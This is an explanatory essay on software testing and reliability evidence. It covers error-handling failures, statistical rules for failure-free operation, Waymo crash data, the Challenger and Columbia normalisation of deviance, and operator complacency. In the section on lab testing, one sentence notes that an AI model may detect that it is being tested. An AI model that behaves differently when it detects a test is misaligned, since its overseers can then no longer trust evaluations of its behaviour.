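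Low coverage is a particular problem in error-handling code, which runs only when something else has gone wrong. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five systems that store and process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Of these, 48 were classed as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly.

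Trivial mistakes in error handlers caused 17 of the 48 catastrophic failures. The handler was empty or only logged the error, shut down the entire system for too broad a class of errors, or contained a note such as "TODO" instead of code. In another 11, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault. Simple tests or reviews of error handling could therefore have caught 28 of the 48, or 58%. The other 16 handlers failed in situations their developers had not anticipated.

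These percentages come from only 48 cases in open-source data systems of the early 2010s. Yuan and colleagues also pointed out that they did not see the many errors that software handles correctly, so 92% is not the chance that an error handler will fail.

More recent work does not provide a direct update. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five cloud services, but its categories, such as configuration errors, cascading failures and resource exhaustion, do not separate incidents by how well the software handled an error. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared about 7,000 defects that surfaced after release with the same number that testing had caught in the same projects. The escaped defects were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often, and the code's history distinguished them better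 than its structure did. They also warned of survivorship bias, because researchers design test tools around the bugs that tests already find.

A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 fits the older pattern. Google had installed a new feature region by region from 29 May, but the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the feature reached every region without that code ever running. When such a change came in June, the code met a null pointer, a reference that points to nothing, and had no proper error handling for it, according to the company's report, which Willison (2025) quotes. The engineers had even prepared what they called a "red-button" to switch the feature off, as Congdon (2025) noted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*.

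Of the 198 failures in Yuan and colleagues' full sample, 77% also needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order of events mattered. One failure in HDFS, a file system spread over many machines, took three routine steps. A user uploaded a block of data, then added to it, and then an operator connected a second machine. The system should have copied the block to the new machine, but its list of blocks to copy still showed the block's old version number. The first machine rejected the copy request because the version numbers did not match, so the data stayed on one machine.

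Most failures needed no more than three events, but with 50 kinds of events, there are 125,000 possible sequences of three. If each kind has 20 variants, such as writes to different blocks of data, there are a billion.

Lab testing makes some of these sequences even less likely to occur. HBase, a database, splits a table only when the table grows past a certain size, which may never happen on a freshly installed test system. Most machines in Microsoft's labs were weaker than those in its data centres. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested.

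### Were these misses foreseeable?

After an accident, the missing test usually looks obvious, and people tend to overlook the many equally plausible tests that would have passed. It is fairer to ask whether someone with only the specification and the code could have chosen that test before the failure.

CrowdStrike's case meets that standard. A tester did not need to predict July's rule, because the number of fields in the definition already differed from the number in the code in February. Engineers developed an automatic comparison of the two on the day of the crash. The 21 fields can each be specific or a wildcard, which gives about two million combinations, but 21 tests with one specific field each would have been enough. With some care over the geometry, a tester could also have derived the forgotten 180-degree case from the specification, but not the cosine fault, which requires knowing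 how computers round numbers. Ariane 5's overflow was predictable from the planned flight path, but the partners had left that path out of the unit's requirements.

Yuan and colleagues have evidence about error handlers that does not depend on hindsight. They turned the trivial mistakes into rules for an automatic checker and ran it on current versions of nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 cases of bad practice, along with 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143. One was in an HBase handler with the comment "Will never happen". The code built a time range from a timestamp to that timestamp plus one. If the timestamp was the largest value the computer could store, adding one would produce a number below the start of the range.

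In one failure that developers had not anticipated, a single computer with faulty memory reported that nearly every block of data it read from HDFS was corrupt. The central server accepted the reports and marked the blocks as lost for everyone without checking them. Accepting such a report is reasonable when the disk is at fault. To catch this failure, a tester would have had to think of a case where the disk was healthy and the computer reading it was faulty.

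Yuan and colleagues also found that a unit test, a small test of one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of all the failures they studied. To write such a test, developers have to know which events to include and in what order, and for these failures they learned that from a user's report. The 77% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of failures that testers should have caught.

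## What a period without failures does and does not prove

Ordinary use puts a system through far more conditions than any set of tests, so a few months without a failure are real evidence that it works. How much they prove depends on how often the system would have failed if it were faulty.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose that each use of a system fails with the same probability p, and that one use has no effect on the next. A use can be a refund, a request to a server or a mile of driving. Each use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row go well with probability

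(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use, it has about a 90% chance of completing 100 uses without a failure, so a run of that length proves little. Its chance of completing 3,000 uses without a failure is only about 5%. Someone who sees 3,000 uses without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per use is below 1 in 1,000.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n, which gives about 3/p when p is small. For 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/p.

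Here, "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the stated bound, a run with so few failures would occur at most 5% of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is very different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

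The rule puts an upper bound on how often a system fails, but it can't show that the system has no fault. The invented refund agent, for example, mishandles requests for exactly $500. After 3,000 correct decisions, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong. If one request in 5,000 triggers the fault, that claim is true, but the agent still had a 55% chance of handling all 3,000 requests correctly (0.9998³⁰⁰⁰).

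### Targets too strict to demonstrate

For some systems, one failure in 1,000 uses is far too many. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

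Also in 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which calculates how long it would take to test for such a target. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years. To claim the target with 95% confidence, the testers would need to run the units for about three times as long without a failure.

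Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

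*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The US death rate it used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the 3/p rule, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74 after one failure.

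Littlewood and Strigini asked a more practical question: after a clean period, how long is the system likely to keep going? For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived this formula:

probability of no failure in the next period = past clean time / (past clean time + next period)

If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system, 90 days without a failure imply a 50% chance of another 90 and about a 20% chance of another year without a failure. Complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, since most engineers know something about how a product was built, but a short test adds little to that knowledge. For example, an observer who sees 1,000 clean hours and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

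### Flaws with rare triggers

These calculations treat all uses alike, but a system's overall failure rate is a sum over different conditions:

failure rate = sum of (how often each condition occurs × how often it causes a failure)

A record of ordinary use consists mostly of common conditions. A boundary condition may cause a failure every time it occurs and still add almost nothing to the total number of failures, because it rarely occurs.

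Suppose that a flaw's trigger occurs at random, on average once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months), and always causes a failure. A system with this flaw runs for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The expected number of triggers in that time is 0.216, and the probability of none is e^−0.216, or about 0.81. About four out of five systems with the flaw would run for 90 days without a failure.

Now suppose that an engineer thought at the start that there was a 50% chance that the system had this flaw. A system without the flaw is certain to get through the 90 days, as far as this flaw is concerned. By Bayes' theorem, the engineer's belief after the clean period should be

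(0.5 × 0.81) / (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.45

Three months without a failure have lowered the belief from 50% to 45%. It would take about 3.4 years without a failure to lower it to 5%.

The result is very different for flaws with more frequent triggers:

| Average time between triggers | Chance of a clean 90 days if the flaw exists | Belief in the flaw afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
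| One week | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.001% |
| 30 days | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 hours | 81% | 45% |
| Ten years | 98% | 49% |

Ninety days without a failure practically rule out a flaw that would cause one every week, so an operator has good reason to feel more confident. It would be a mistake to extend that confidence to the cases in the last two rows.

### Why a thousand machines may count as one

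Running many copies of a system can solve this problem if the trigger occurs independently on each machine, as an unusual request from one customer would. A thousand machines accumulate 2.16 million hours in 90 days and should encounter such a trigger about 216 times. If none of them failed, that would be overwhelming evidence against the flaw.

But some triggers affect all the machines at once, such as a calendar date, a surge in total traffic, or a faulty file sent to every server. If such an event occurs once in 10,000 hours, either all thousand machines encounter it in the same hour or none do. The chance of 90 days without a failure is therefore still 81%, and the engineer's belief is still 45%. The extra machines add evidence about other flaws but not about this one, and they make the failure much worse when it comes.

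The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what an operator counts as a trial. Before the update that crashed its customers' computers, CrowdStrike had sent out four others with the same type of rule. Those updates ran successfully on a huge number of computers, but they were only four trials of whether the next update would be safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar question, how far to trust a development method that has always worked. For someone with no prior opinion, n successes in n trials imply a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. By this formula, the chance of failure after four successes is one in six.

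The same applies to the 68 installations that officials said went smoothly before the US ground stop. By the 3/p rule, 68 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 4% per installation, however many hours the installed devices had run.

### When the conditions change

A clean record also depends on the system's operational profile during that period. Suppose the trigger in the 90-day example starts to occur once a week, because traffic has grown or the company has signed up a different kind of customer. The failure rate from that flaw rises about 60-fold, even though the software is unchanged. Similarly, Ariane 4's successful flights were weak evidence that the same code would work on a faster rocket.

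Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Later researchers found ways to apply some of the evidence to a new environment, but only by making assumptions about how the old and new conditions are related.

Strictly, a record of operation without failures applies only to the software version that produced it, unless someone can show that later changes don't affect the result. A service that releases a new version every week may have run well for years, but never for more than a week on the same version.

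### Do these statistics apply to software at all?

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that statistical methods of estimating reliability mostly do not apply to software. Metal parts corrode and wear out, but a program in the same state with the same input always does the same thing. Under the 3/p rule, about 3/p uses without a failure give 95% confidence that the chance of failure per use is below p. The rule assumes that every use has the same chance of failure, which Daniels and Tudor think is rarely true. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that can hold numbers only up to 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next use. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it completes 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and fails the next day.

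Two replies appeared the same year. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the date example a textbook mistake, because an assessor needs a proper sample of all the dates on which the system will run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, made the same point in terms of the operational profile. Future dates lie outside the observed profile, so the 35,040 hours never justified any confidence about them. In the counter example, the uses are independent only if the program returns to the same starting state before each one. On this view, the uncertainty is about when the program will receive an input that makes it fail, so the program itself need not behave randomly.

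The replies are right that these examples break the rules of the method and so do not refute it. But to follow the rules, an assessor must know which inputs matter. Ladkin recounts an experiment in which researchers jammed GPS signals in the North Sea and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component took its timing from GPS signals. If an expert assessor can miss an input like this, Daniels and Tudor's warning remains a good one for complex systems, even if their general conclusion goes too far.

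Daniels and Tudor also disagree with Ladkin about whether a million copies running for one hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. They say no, while Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. The two cases are equivalent if the system resets itself completely before each use. But the Patriot's clock error grew the longer the system ran, so a thousand batteries that restarted every four hours would have revealed nothing about what happens after 100 hours.

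The method works best for simple systems with modest targets. The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, because the plant also had other protection. According to Littlewood and Strigini's reply, engineers eventually showed with statistical tests that it met this target. Computers can also run some tests much faster than the same cases would arise in real use. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) cites a figure of 4.61 million tests without a failure to support a failure probability below one in a million at 99% confidence. Ashmore's team ran 320 test cases per second on one processor core, a rate that would complete 4.61 million in about four hours. The result holds only if the mix of test inputs matches real use.

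Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on strict development standards and mathematical proofs that the code is correct. (Tudor's company sells a tool for such proofs.) They point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a loosely stated statistical argument, and that the evidence came after the aircraft entered service. Proving that code meets its requirements also doesn't show that those requirements are safe at boundary conditions. As Daniels and Tudor acknowledge, the flight-control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe when a sensor failed.

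### Conservative Bayesian inference

The engineer's 50% in the 90-day example was arbitrary, and a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify all of those probabilities, and when there have been no failures, the result depends heavily on them.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the starting beliefs they can defend. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, from design reviews and earlier tests, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. Infinitely many sets of starting beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the set that gives the lowest confidence once the evidence is included, and the assessor claims no more than that.

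Suppose that the assessor wants to claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. When there are no failures, the worst case has two parts. The favourable 90% sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the assessor's statement allows. The other 10% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n clean uses, the assessor's confidence is at least

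0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The assessor's confidence rises from 90% to 95% after about 830 failure-free uses. Starting from 50%, it would take about 3,300. Good evidence from before the release can therefore replace a lot of operating time, but somebody has to be able to defend that evidence. The 95% here is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% in the 3/p rule.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) showed that even this cautious method can give overly optimistic results if the failure records are coarse. The paper considers a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse record contains only the total number of failures.

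The type of failure can make an enormous difference to an assessment after one failure, but ignoring it makes no difference while there are none. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence that it meets a very strict target, and then fails once. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion. If the second assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make this type of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough.

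A single failure can be much stronger evidence than the total suggests, because if good monitors almost never miss a danger, one miss is a strong sign that this monitor is not a good one. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible mix and using the lowest result.

They also examined the case where successive uses may not be independent. A sceptic can then suppose that the system spends long stretches in easy conditions, where it almost never fails, and does badly elsewhere. At first, a clean run raises the assessor's confidence. But as it gets longer, it begins to fit the sceptic's theory better than the theory that the system is good and fails occasionally at random, because such a system should have failed by then. The guaranteed confidence eventually falls towards zero.

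These are worst-case results with illustrative numbers, and zero confidence means only that the evidence does not support the claim, not that the system is bad. Still, the sceptic's theory fairly describes Microsoft's gateway between July and November 2026.

### What a large fleet can show: Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has enough data to prove a good deal about common events. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) than an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

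These figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. Differences this large can't be luck, so if they are misleading, the comparison itself must be unfair.

Waymo adjusted the crash figures for human drivers to keep the comparison fair. They exclude freeways, give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. One remaining problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, so fewer people are there to be hurt in a crash.

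*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The rate of all reportable crashes varied more by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

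Nobody can yet make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

The evidence is much weaker for rarer events. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reported that Waymo does not have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but at the death rate they used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet with one or two deaths could have been lucky. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the record also comes only from city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance, so it is poor evidence about other roads.

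Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose a situation arises once in 10 million miles and the car always handles it badly enough to injure someone. It would account for about 27 of the 183 injury crashes, and fixing it completely would improve Waymo's headline figure only from 82% to 85%. Waymo has recalled its software over particular situations while its overall figures were good. Finding such a pattern requires reading the individual crash reports, and the IIHS researchers warned that reading them by hand will not be sustainable as the fleets grow.

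## How organisations come to trust a clean record

A long run without failures changes how people operate a system, and some of those changes use up the margin that kept the record clean. Suppose the invented refund agent hands difficult requests to the shop's staff, who must decide each one within 24 hours. The payment provider cancels any refund still open after 48 hours, but nobody at the shop knows this. After a busy holiday some customers wait 30 hours, and nobody complains. The manager accepts 30 hours and resets the alarm to 36 so that it stops going off. Since the staff now seem to have time to spare, the shop doesn't replace someone who leaves. The next holiday the longest wait is 40 hours, which looks like a small overrun because everyone compares it with the 36-hour alarm instead of the original 24-hour limit.

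Each of these decisions is reasonable given the one before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this process the normalisation of deviance. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the term means that people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint between the steel segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

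In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although it was designed to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, warned in January 1978 that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure. NASA and Thiokol later used larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design, and the shuttle then began to fly.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
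|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened | Marshall stopped classing the second ring as a backup, and NASA headquarters waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two joints had erosion after the same flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and NASA kept flying |
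| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, hot gas had passed the first ring in several joints and heat had reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and NASA kept flying |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second was damaged | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last |

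The original design allowed no erosion of the O-rings. By 1984 the argument for flying was that the calculated maximum erosion was 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring eroded by almost twice the calculated maximum. Marshall's project manager explained that the calculation had assumed the ring would seal, and this one had not. He blamed the preflight leak test, and Marshall raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints.

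The leak test itself contributed to the damage by blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings, which let hot gas through. Nozzle rings were damaged on 12% of flights at the original test pressure, 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. Engineers knew about the connection and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each joint passed the test.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to the claim that the rings had a safety margin. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beams crack a third of the way through under the expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not supposed to crack.

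At Challenger's last launch, the booster joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Thiokol had already tested how well the O-rings sprang back when the metal moved. At 75°F a ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The night before the launch, managers looked for a link between temperature and damage but compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53 and 75°F. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

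Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. By the 3/p rule, the 24 safe returns before it ruled out only a loss rate above about 12% per flight. Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

Seventeen years later, foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank during a launch and hit Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history similar to that of the O-rings. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that technicians replaced more than 300. Foam came off on most later flights too. As the shuttles kept landing safely,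 NASA staff came to see the damage as a maintenance job.

Large pieces of foam came off a ramp near where the tank joined the shuttle. After such a loss, NASA normally declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", which somebody had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. In October 2002 a piece of the ramp tore the insulation on a booster. This time managers assigned only an "action", a lower category, and let its deadline slip past the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

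The briefing that cleared the first of the two flights relied heavily on the record. According to its slides, foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, and the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before, which, as the board pointed out, meant it was just as high. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would stay intact, but it started its count after three known losses and made no allowance for flights without usable pictures. The board found seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%.

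NASA notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. That chapter is therefore not independent support for Vaughan's theory. The minutes, slides and changed classifications elsewhere in the report are better evidence, because NASA staff produced them before anyone knew the outcome.

### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

In 1988 debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, exposing the skin beneath to the heat of re-entry. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under that spot. The mission's commander later told the Columbia board that without it the heat might have burned through. An event like this, in which chance helps prevent a disaster, is called a near miss.

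In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near misses. Participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so participants were giving the manager credit for luck.

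In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone received the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier option more often. A mission that survives by luck is still evidence of safety, but if ten of 100 earlier missions failed, it lowers the estimated failure rate only from 10% to 9.9%. Dillon and Tinsley also found that the near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability.

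Participants have nothing at stake when they decide about a fictional mission, so these experiments might exaggerate the effect. But the effect has some support from real decisions. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their flood insurance lapse.

The wording of a report may also matter. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave people scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. They took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and less when they saw it as one that almost did. Someone reporting on Atlantis could truthfully write that the shuttle landed safely with one tile missing, or that a plate in the right place may have saved the crew. The second version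 would probably make readers more careful.

### Rasmussen's model: pressure towards a limit nobody sees

Misjudged near misses explain why people tolerate a smaller safety margin, and pressure to reduce costs and workload helps explain why the margin shrinks. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described three limits on an organisation's operations. It goes broke past the first, overloads its staff past the second and has accidents past the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and staff find easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. Both tend to move the organisation closer to the third. In his original caption, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), Rasmussen called this migration very likely when the pressures are strong.

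Organisations can easily see costs and workload in their accounts and in people's working hours. The safety limit is much harder to see, especially in a system with several safeguards, where skipping one usually has no effect while the others hold. In the refund example, the shop knows exactly what it saves by not replacing an employee but doesn't know the 48-hour limit exists.

NASA was under both kinds of pressure before Columbia's last flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle's budget and workforce had each shrunk by more than 40% in a decade. Managers also had to launch a part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the board thought this deadline had influenced the decision to keep flying after the foam loss of October 2002.

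Rasmussen's model is better at explaining drift than at predicting accidents. It gives no way to measure how far an organisation is from the safety limit, and almost any accident can be made to fit it afterwards. In practice, it helps people decide where to look, for instance at safeguards that staff have stopped using because nothing went wrong when they skipped them.

### Knight Capital: a record with no warnings in it

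Old software may fail without any warning, unlike the O-rings and the foam, which gave repeated warnings. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, used an automated router that split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, described what followed in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

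In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the code that stopped an old feature of its order router when an order was complete, and they did not retest the feature. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old feature. When certain orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old feature, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, which included failing to review its own controls adequately.

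The feature had been a latent defect for seven years, but it had caused no trouble because nobody ran it. Its clean record was therefore no evidence of how it would behave if someone did. The lack of trouble is probably also why nobody removed it, though this is inferred from the sequence of events.

### When is confidence justified?

This argument can be taken too far. Engineers expected many anomalies on each mission, so the shuttle could never have flown if each one had grounded it. Feynman compared flying with eroded O-rings to Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison could be made only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA staff saw one incident at a time, often followed by several clean flights. They also stopped launches, sometimes for months, over problems that looked more serious,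 such as faulty wiring.

The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight is stronger for Columbia than for Challenger. Six months before Challenger's last flight, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his management that a failed joint could cost lives. The Columbia board found no similar record of growing concern about foam. Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so neither case can show how often drift leads to disaster or how common drift is among software teams.

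Some organisations seem to resist drift. According to research on high-reliability organisations, good design and management can keep human errors from becoming catastrophes, even with dangerous technology. A rival view, normal accident theory, is that complex systems will eventually fail whatever their managers do, and that extra safeguards add complexity. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both views and compared NASA with organisations that had good safety records.

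Naval Reactors runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Its leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if there are none, management must examine the proposal critically itself. The people who set technical requirements are separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, so a manager who is running late cannot simply waive a requirement. The programme has taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident since 1996.

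The Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the 3/p rule, this clean record rules out only a rate above about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, and it cannot show which of the Navy's practices prevented accidents. The board's figures for rocket launches are more informative because they include failures. Launches that the independent Aerospace Corporation had checked for the US Air Force failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the rockets they used.

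A comparison within the shuttle programme avoids some of these difficulties. Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had loosened much as they had for the O-rings. Originally, NASA approved a running time only after two samples had run for twice that long without failure. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the new limit, which left no margin. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely.

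The shuttle's software team worked for the same agency but did the opposite. After the programmers had tested their code, a separate group tried to find faults in it as a critical customer would. The team treated any error this group found as very serious and traced how it had arisen, to avoid similar mistakes. The group had found only about six errors. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman advised against the cut, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

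The software team had good reason to trust its code because it kept its standard fixed and went on looking for errors, whereas the engine managers changed their standard to fit the results. Relaxing a limit can still be right if engineers understand why the anomaly occurs and have tested a more severe case under the conditions they expect. Thiokol's laboratory test met part of that requirement by showing that a damaged ring could seal, but it did not cover a ring that never sealed or one too cold to spring back.

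The same distinction applies to the Microsoft gateway, with its "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". The team may have understood each of those failures and known how much room it had left, or it may have stopped asking about them. To tell which, an investigator would need to know who judged the failures acceptable, what limit they used, and whether that limit moved over the ten years.

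## Why operators stop checking automation that usually works

Organisations often keep a person watching their automation as a last safeguard, but that person has seen the same clean record as everyone else. Suppose the refund shop asks an employee to approve each of the agent's proposed payments. In the first week, the employee opens every order and compares the dates. After three months and several thousand correct proposals, the employee clicks "approve" while talking on the phone, without opening the order.

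Complacency means checking automation less than its actual risk of failure calls for, usually after it has worked well. But operators can miss errors without being complacent, because attention fades during a long watch and people overlook rare things more often than common ones, even when no automation is involved. Reliable automation also gives operators a reason to look at something else.

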